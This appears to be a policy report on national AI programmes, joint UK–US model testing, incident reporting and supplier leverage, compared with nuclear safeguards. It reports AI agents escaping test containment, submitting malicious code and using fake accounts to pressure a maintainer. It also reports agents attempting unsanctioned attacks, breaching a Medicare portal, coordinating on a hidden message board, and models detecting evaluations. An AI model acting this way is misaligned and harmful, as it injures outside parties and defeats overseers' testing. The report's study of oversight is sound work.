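Woodward and Rogoyski argue, largely on grounds of cost, that most countries should aim to run models independently and give up on training frontier ones. They estimate that a country could run capable open-weight models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million more. A frontier training programme cost hundreds of millions in 2026, and forecasts for late 2027 range from one to three billion dollars per model.

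A country would also have to spend more each year to keep up. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. On that trend, a government that spent $500 million to match the leaders one year would need $1.75 billion the next. It would also need researchers with experience that few people outside the leading companies have.

Matching an older model's performance, by contrast, quickly gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. After three years, the same performance would take about one twenty-third of the compute, so a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would cost around $2 million in 2026, even without better chips. This helps explain why more countries now train models from scratch. About 40 percent of the model projects in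 the CNAS index do so, although two-thirds of their models have fewer than 70 billion weights, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

The main objection is that a trailing model may not be good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this and call such a model "a floor, not parity". Attackers can also use open-weight models, and some will find ways to misuse closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A defender needs at least the same model to compete with such an attacker on equal terms.

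This objection matters most when the user has an opponent. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a national model well behind the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino has no opponent in this work, so it loses little by using an older model. But for a cyber-defence agency or an army, a six-month lag could decide whether it finds a flaw before an attacker does. For such work, a country still needs frontier access from abroad, and its own system mainly makes an interruption to that access less damaging.

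A second objection is that even the modest version takes skills and money that many governments lack. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many sovereign AI efforts have neither clear funding nor technical expertise. For such governments, sharing is probably more realistic than building alone, and European countries already share supercomputers. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

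### How these programmes test their own models

Governments have published much more about the size of their national models than about how they test them for safety. CNAS lists a "national benchmark evaluator" among the partners for A.X K1, but such an evaluator compares how well models perform rather than checking whether they help with cyberattacks or weapons. The consortium has published the model's weights, so anyone can alter its safeguards.

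At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral, Naver, the Emirati company G42 and the Abu Dhabi institute that makes Falcon joined American developers in voluntarily promising to test frontier models for severe risks and publish their safety frameworks. The promises apply to the developers rather than their governments, and each developer sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless. A ministry that adapts Llama to its national language therefore cannot rely on Meta's safety tests and needs to repeat them on its own version, in its own language. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national testing capacity, including trained staff, would cost tens of millions of dollars a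 year, which is much less than the price of a large data centre.

Most national models are too small for AI laws to require much of their developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then test it for such risks and report serious incidents. Mistral's largest models can fall under this rule. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations.

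Training A.X K1 took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations by a standard estimate, which multiplies six operations by the number of weights active at a time (33 billion) and the number of tokens in the training text (about 10 trillion). That is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of South Korea's. The Korean threshold is the same as the Diffusion Rule's and is outdated for the same reason.

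## Joint safety standards and who gets to test the models

The models that could seriously harm an ally are mainly foreign, and the ally cannot make them safer alone. It needs to coordinate on safety with the supplier's government. That means measuring models in the same way, jointly testing some of them, agreeing which results count as dangerous, telling each other when something goes wrong, and deciding in advance how to respond.

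| Part | What an ally needs | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measurements | The tests and methods, but no special access to a model | An international network that compares methods |
| Joint tests | Access before release, with safeguards off | Voluntary testing, mainly by Britain and the United States |
| Common danger thresholds | Test results, and sometimes the amount of training compute | Separate thresholds for each company and legislature |
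| Notice of incidents | Someone with a duty to report, and a deadline | Legal deadlines in the EU, patchy arrangements elsewhere |
| Agreed response | A say in whether a model stays in use | Nothing between allies |

The parties use very different thresholds. OpenAI classes its GPT-6 Astra model as having a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). That label comes from OpenAI's own safety framework, so it does not commit the British government to anything, and another company could label an equally capable model differently. The EU and South Korea both base their thresholds on training compute, but the thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

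### The network of institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. A year later they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The network mostly works on how to measure things, as its new name suggests.

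Its members have run three joint exercises. In late 2024, testers from Britain, the United States and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether they got the same results. In the second exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The third, in 2025, examined fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which any member could download without permission. That was a sensible way to begin, but it did not address who may test an unreleased American model.

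AISI and CAISI have gone further together. They agreed to cooperate in April 2024, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both need the companies' consent. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has more leverage than AISI, because an American company that refuses it has to worry about what the Commerce Department might do next, while a company that refuses AISI risks little more than bad publicity.

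### The test of Kimi K3

The best-documented recent joint test by UK AISI and CAISI was of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave anyone assessing the risk from the weights a few days' warning.

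They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into an attack. The model earns credit for each stage it completes. It first has to reach the faulty code and make it crash, then read and write the program's memory at will, then control what the program does next, and finally run any code on the target's machine.

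The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a break-in at a small company. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
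| Flaws (of 41) that led to running any code | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, in 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives the American average on ExploitBench. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model on cyber work until then.

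Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it did complete the full break-in in The Last Ones once. This matters because Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier, in April 2026, and anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3.

The samples are small. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of such flaws, a model that failed on all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 7 percent. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, and six in ten with a rate from about 26 to 88 percent. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap than the number of complete break-ins, because failed attempts also count toward it.

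The institutes also placed the models on a combined scale of cyber ability, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91 percent of the time. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on more tests. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and AISI planned to examine the model more fully once the weights were public.

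The test probably overstates what Kimi K3 could do to a real business, because the simulated company had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted way in. But the American models ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account therefore gets much less than 28.5 steps' worth of help from the American models. This makes the gap in the help available to criminals smaller than the gap in the table, and Kimi K3 could even give them more help than the American models do.

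The test was a quick, public example of coordination that was useful to both countries. It was also politically easy, because neither government risked embarrassing one of its own companies or needed a favour from the other to access the model.

### A standard set by the supplier and one set by a buyer

It is harder to settle whose rules apply to American models. The US government set out its approach to its own companies in President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* explains that the order promised the voluntary review in the 30 days before release would not become a "licensing regime". Before Trump signed the order, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a plan to involve intelligence agencies in the reviews, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo in *White House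 Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

In late June OpenAI's executives said that no voluntary framework existed yet, even though officials were already asking the company to stagger a release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that officials met AI companies on 4 August to settle the details, and that the pre-release reviews would cover only closed models, not open models from American companies such as Meta and Nvidia. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC's sources, reports that by then the government was also approving the lists of organisations that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models.

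Allies are at a disadvantage under this standard because they cannot read it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes growing concern that the administration has kept its security framework from the public. A hospital in Leeds may learn that a model has undergone American review without learning which tests the review included or what score would have failed the model. The open-weight models that an ally might keep as a fallback get no American review.

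The European Union has set a standard as a buyer. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how companies can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Any developer that sells a covered model in the EU must meet the Act's requirements, whether or not it signed the code.

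The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A signatory must write down in advance which levels of risk it will accept and assess risks including cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and help with biological and chemical weapons. It reports its findings to the Commission's AI Office around the time the model goes on sale. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

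The EU got all this without hosting any of the leading American developers, which is good evidence that a recipient can set terms if its market is large enough. But the code works only on companies that want to sell there, so a buyer's standard is weakest for the models that the supplier most wants to keep at home. If a developer limits a dangerous model to American organisations, the EU has no sale to attach conditions to, unless the company also sells a more protected version of it in Europe, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

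### The hold on British testing

Britain has no such law. Companies have let AISI test their models voluntarily, and some of that testing stopped in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. It gave American testers access before release but not AISI, which Business Matters describes as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The model was available only to approved American organisations, so AISI could not open an account and test it as a customer. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the news prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

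OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and AISI had tested Astra before its release. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) also says that AISI was still getting other companies' models before release.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

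| Model | Launched | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |

Anthropic seems to have complied, though it declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI's response is less clear because it declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is also unclear whether the White House's request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it does, but he dates the instruction to September, and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. Officials may have spoken to Anthropic earlier, or the company may have decided on its own to hold the model back after its trouble with the Commerce Department in June. In its announcement,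 Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

A senior official told Politico that having the US review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early look at Astra does not disprove this, since American testers could have finished before the British ones started. But a policy that applied to every model would not explain why AISI saw Astra in time but not Mythos 5.1.

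The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable for a model like Mythos 5.1, because if it can find unknown flaws in government networks, officials will want to fix them before even friendly foreigners learn of them. The concern is a weaker reason for holding back models that, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the companies had already launched.

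A better argument, which none of the officials quoted in these reports made, was that AISI had let a dangerous model out onto the live internet in July.

The institute had given several models a cybersecurity puzzle with safeguards off and internet access on, as was then its normal practice. On 28 July its security team noticed odd data transfers and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models together accounted for one in 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI's later investigation (2026). Nobody was harmed,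 and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Still, a supplier could fairly ask a foreign tester to show that it can contain a model before the supplier sends another.

AISI had caught Mythos 5.1's predecessor trying to trick the software maintainer, but in September the institute could not check before release whether the new version would do the same.

### The reversal and what AISI has tested since

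On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says American developers could again show their models to Britain before release without running afoul of the administration. The British and American accounts give few details about the reasons. The *Telegraph* credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who was due to give a speech on AI security the next day. That may well be true, but a minister's office would also welcome that account. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters.

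The administration's position on safety had been shifting anyway. On 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. AISI had also just given Washington a reason to value its work. On 28 September, during the hold, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which found that Astra attempted attacks outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models. This time another AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. It is hard to know whether anyone in the White House read the paper.

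Access seems to have resumed, since AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is a problem for testers because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

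The day before, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test other companies' models on it later.

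The hold did limited damage. It lasted weeks, and the public record shows one model that AISI clearly failed to see in time. But the White House can withdraw Britain's restored permission again with a phone call. The permission does not oblige any company to share anything, and it came with no published terms on how long AISI gets to test, which country tests first, or what happens if they disagree. The two governments also differ on safety standards. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, has promised to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common standards, while President Trump has favoured self-regulation and presided over the signing of an industry accord based on it.

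### Telling an ally about an incident

Testing before release will not catch everything, so allies also need to hear quickly when a model causes trouble abroad. A case in Australia suggests they may not hear quickly.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, at least nine weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

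Australia is one of the United States' closest allies. It belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, was a founding member of the network of AI institutes, and was in the favoured tier for chips in 2025. None of these arrangements got the news to the Australian government sooner. They give governments people to contact, but someone must also have a duty to contact them.

The EU's code requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. OpenAI signed the code, so it would probably have had to report a comparable breach of a French health portal within five days if the breach was serious enough. It had no such duty to the Australian government.

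A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach doesn't help if nobody notices the breach. AISI detected its own incident, contained it within about an hour and told the public seven days later, but it was monitoring its own systems for strange traffic at the time. For incidents in the field, the developer usually has the best information because it holds the records of what its agent did, while the victim may see only an ordinary-looking login.

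The British plan to tighten reporting rules for operators of critical infrastructure, which Narayan was preparing to announce in October, would not have solved Australia's problem, because operators cannot report a breach they have missed. The American task force's rule rightly puts the duty on developers. But a report to Washington helps Canberra only if American officials pass it on, and they might hesitate if the incident embarrassed a leading company or revealed something about a model they wanted to keep quiet. Allies would do better with a rule requiring developers to tell the affected country's government directly, at the same time as their own.

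### What a second tester adds

There is a case against Britain retesting a model that CAISI has already examined. Skilled testers are scarce, and every day of testing delays a model that might also help defenders. Each extra testing organisation is also another place from which a model can escape, as AISI learned in July.

Having both institutes test a model adds more than a check for mistakes, because they tend to look for different problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives an example from ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. AISI concentrated on the safeguards against biological misuse and sent in more than a dozen reports of weaknesses there. If either institute had not taken part, most of its findings would have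 been missed.

Having two testers also makes it possible to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose CAISI finds ten ways past a model's safeguards and AISI, working separately, finds eight, of which four are the same. AISI has caught four of CAISI's ten, so it seems to catch about 40 percent of the weaknesses. If its eight are 40 percent of the total, there are about 20 in all. Together the institutes have found 14, so roughly six remain for attackers to find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the testers work independently and that all weaknesses are about equally easy to find. If both testers favour the same obvious ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate requires comparing both lists, which is a good reason for a supplier to let both institutes test the model and for the institutes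 to share what they find.

The Mythos 5 incident is more awkward evidence. Britain and the United States both reviewed Fable 5, the same underlying model, before its release in June, as the think tank CEPA notes. Yet AISI discovered the attempted attack on the software maintainer seven weeks later, when its security team spotted unusual traffic during an experiment with a different purpose. Reviews by two governments therefore don't guarantee that problems will be found before release, and testers find some of them by luck. But having more testers makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem in a model already in use.

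A second tester is also useful after an incident, when people disagree about what the results mean. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. That disagreement matters a great deal to anyone about to rely on the newer models, and if Anthropic alone had investigated, the public would have heard only the explanation given by the company that sells them.

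Private assessors could do some of this work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

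In some respects, private assessors are better placed than a government to test models. They can watch a model over months, whereas AISI may get a few weeks before release, and they can talk to the engineers who trained it. They also have a record of uncovering problems. METR investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. And because private assessors are not foreign governments, the September request to hold models back from AISI would not obviously have applied to them.

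For an ally, non-government testers such as METR are still a poor substitute for government ones. The AI company chooses them, sets the terms and can decline to renew the arrangement. They lack a government's classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, which a tester needs to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is truly dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Their foreign staff could lose access under an export order, as AISI's testers did in June. They also don't work for the British or Australian government. If AISI found that a model could break into hospital systems, it could warn British hospitals the same day. If METR found the same thing, Anthropic would hear of it first, and the British health service would have to wait for the published report, possibly with the relevant paragraph redacted.

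## The argument that dependence lets the supplier raise standards

US officials have believed since the 1950s that selling nuclear technology abroad gives them a say in how other countries use it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes doing the same with AI. Under his plan, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier models.

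The general argument has four premises:

1. The supplier controls something that the recipient cannot soon replace.
2. The supplier's government wants high safety standards.
3. It spends its leverage on those standards and not on other things.
4. The recipient complies instead of leaving.

If all four are true, dependence makes AI safer, and an ally that builds its own system may weaken a useful source of pressure. But the supplier can have great power over its allies without making any model safer if even one of the four is false.

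### How much a recipient will accept

Suppose access to the supplier's chips or models is worth A to a recipient, its best alternative is worth B, and switching would cost s. The supplier will continue to provide access only if the recipient meets a condition that costs it c. A recipient that accepts ends up with A − c, and one that leaves ends up with B − s. It therefore accepts only if A − c is at least B − s, which means:

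c ≤ A − B + s

Suppose access is worth 100 to the recipient, the alternative is worth 70, and switching costs are 10. Leaving would then make the recipient worse off by 100 − 70 + 10 = 40, so it would accept a testing requirement that imposed a burden of 35 but would leave over one that imposed a burden of 45.

If the recipient values access at only 80 because the supplier might withdraw it, the limit falls to 80 − 70 + 10 = 20. A one-fifth drop in the value of access has halved the supplier's leverage, because leverage depends on how much better access is than leaving.

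The risk of withdrawal needed to have this effect depends on how well the recipient has prepared. If a sudden cut-off would leave it with nothing, a 20 percent risk reduces the value of access from 100 to 80. If it could always switch to the alternative, worth 60, the risk would have to be 50 percent to do the same. At a 20 percent risk, this better-prepared recipient values access at 92 and accepts conditions that lower that value by up to 32. A supplier can therefore gain leverage by letting its allies keep a fallback, provided the fallback doesn't become good enough to replace the original.

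The formula assumes that a recipient will lose access if it refuses the condition. If the recipient expects to keep access anyway, it has no reason to accept any cost, however dependent it is. The costs of all the supplier's conditions count towards the same limit. If a recipient with a limit of 40 has already agreed to security measures costing 15 and investments costing 20, the supplier can ask for safety measures costing at most 5.

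A recipient may also accept a condition and then break it. Cheating saves it c, but in the first example it loses 40 if the supplier catches it and cuts it off. If the chance of getting caught is one in two, the recipient has reason to comply only if c is at most 20. Good inspections can therefore matter as much as dependence.

### What AI has in common with reactors and warheads

Nuclear technology is a useful precedent because a few countries supplied it, it was expensive, and its spread could be very dangerous. But it differs from AI in who owns it, who buys it and how easily people can copy it.

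| | Reactors and fuel | US weapons stationed with allies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | In the 1950s, the US government for enriched fuel, companies for much of the equipment | US government | Mostly companies |
| Can a recipient copy it? | Not the fuel, though know-how spreads | Not without its own weapons programme | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Civilian market | Electricity producers | None | Businesses, public services and individuals |
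| What the recipient keeps needing | New fuel every year or two | Permission to use the weapon | Online access every day, or new chips to grow |

Private ownership of AI models makes it harder for a government to plan how to use its leverage. The US government could decide for itself when to release a warhead or sell enriched uranium. It can stop Anthropic from selling a model, but Anthropic loses the revenue and may want different conditions on the sale, or none.

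Copying matters even more, because once an ally has downloaded a model's weights, the supplier has no further delivery at which to revisit the terms. A fuel supplier can revisit them with every delivery, since a power station uses up its fuel. A chip supplier can do so only when the owner wants more chips.

The civilian market gives a supplier more leverage because so many people value access, but it also makes conditions harder to check. Inspectors cannot watch every company that has adapted a model the way they can visit every power reactor in a country. Cutting off access also hurts hospitals and small businesses that had no part in the government's decision to break a condition.

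### Safeguards as the price of nuclear supply

A civilian nuclear programme can help a country build a bomb. Power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Enrichment plants, which make reactor fuel by concentrating one type of uranium, can also make uranium for weapons.

The United States therefore attached safeguards to its exports. The buyer promised to use the exports peacefully, kept accounts of its nuclear material and let inspectors check them. The legal basis is Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets the conditions for cooperation with foreign partners, according to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over most of the inspections.

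American officials thought early on about the leverage they could gain by supplying nuclear technology. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report which predicted that American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would help gain general acceptance for safeguards. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to maintain influence over foreign programmes.

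The conditions later became much broader. In 1978 the United States began to require that a country buying even one American reactor accept safeguards inspections at all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself or bought elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, adopted the same requirement in 1992. An equivalent AI rule would require a country that bought American chips to have all its frontier models tested, whichever chips they ran on.

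Sweden is a good example of how dependence could work. It started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. But by the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them to make weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors running on enriched uranium and ordinary water made more financial sense, but those reactors needed American fuel and came with American inspections.

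The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low partly to encourage countries to choose reactors that ran on it. Miller considers the resulting dependence a significant reason why Sweden did not build a bomb, though not the only one.

Taiwan and South Korea already had nuclear weapons programmes when they began building power reactors in the 1970s. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States also threatened to cut off South Korea's nuclear supplies. Canada, another possible supplier, threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant, which made Canada a less attractive alternative to the United States. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

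It is hard to say how much the fuel mattered in these two cases, because the United States also gave both governments military protection and threatened to reduce it. Miller calls the cases of Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan easy tests of his argument, because all four were American allies or friends.

### Whether nuclear supply did more harm than good

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion after analysing more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor seemed to increase the risk. If he is right, suppliers increased the danger more by sharing the technology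 than they reduced it by imposing conditions.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published responses in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). Kroenig's own research linked weapons programmes to a narrower kind of help, namely enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. That result has also proved fragile, because it disappeared when Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler used more comprehensive measures of each state's capabilities (*Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*).

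Fuhrmann's data also have problems. They come from an early version of a list that James Keeley, a Canadian political scientist, spent about four decades compiling. The list grew from 2,269 entries in 2009 to 4,844 in *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley 2024). Keeley advises researchers to discard the 2009 version and update results that depend on it, and Fuhrmann used an even older version. Keeley also warns that an agreement does not prove that cooperation took place.

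Miller makes a similar objection. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark and New Zealand, signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller instead counts a country as having an energy programme only if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction.

His basic comparison covers the years 1954 to 2000:

| In a given year, the country had | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years observed |
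|---|---|---|
| No operating power reactor | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| An operating power reactor | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| A power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme easier and may help explain why the second pair of figures looks bad for nuclear exports. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences like these. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any.

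These results rest on very few events. The percentages imply that only one country with an operating reactor started a weapons programme, compared with 14 countries without a reactor. If a second country with a reactor had started one, the rate would have been 0.34 percent, higher than the rate for countries without reactors. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. His data are good evidence against a large harmful effect, but they do not show that dependence made countries less likely to seek weapons.

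Of the countries that sought nuclear weapons, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes obtained them, as did three of the eight without. Miller thinks the overall effect of these programmes is close to zero because they make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder.

He says the political difficulty arises because a country with reactors attracts more attention from foreign intelligence agencies and is more exposed to sanctions. In 60 declassified American assessments of weapons programmes, analysts underestimated the country's progress 15 percent of the time if it had an energy programme and 52 percent if it did not. But they overestimated countries with energy programmes far more often, so the extra attention did not make them much more accurate. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking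 weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without one.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. A physicist who trains abroad takes the knowledge home and needs nothing more from the supplier, whereas a power station needs fuel and parts for decades, so only the power station gives the supplier lasting leverage. For AI, this suggests that sharing weights or know-how would make a recipient more capable without giving the supplier much influence over how the recipient uses that capability.

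### When dependence was not enough

Four countries built nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes, and the United States used its leverage badly or not at all in each case. France designed its reactors to produce plutonium without foreign supplies, and the United States never threatened it with sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. South African leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb, so they saw little to gain by complying.

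West Germany depended on American troops and nuclear weapons to protect it from the Soviet Union. It promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but even under this protection it kept looking for ways to obtain them until it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from this history that protecting an ally may not be enough to stop it from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it.

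This fits the leverage formula, since an ally that expects protection whatever it does loses nothing by refusing a condition. It is also a reason for caution in using the West German case as a precedent for AI, because Washington was threatening the country's survival, and losing access to Claude is not comparable. To get the same leverage over an AI standard, the United States would have to link it to defence, which seems out of proportion for most disputes about model testing.

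Competition between suppliers has weakened American leverage in recent nuclear deals. In 2009 the UAE accepted the strictest terms, the "gold standard", which meant allowing more intrusive IAEA inspections and promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. American negotiators repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia for both commitments, but it refused, according to a former head of the State Department bureau responsible, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026). He says that rival suppliers are less scrupulous about such terms, which undercuts the American position. He infers that the Trump administration stopped insisting on the two commitments, because press coverage of the latest US-Saudi nuclear agreement does not mention them.

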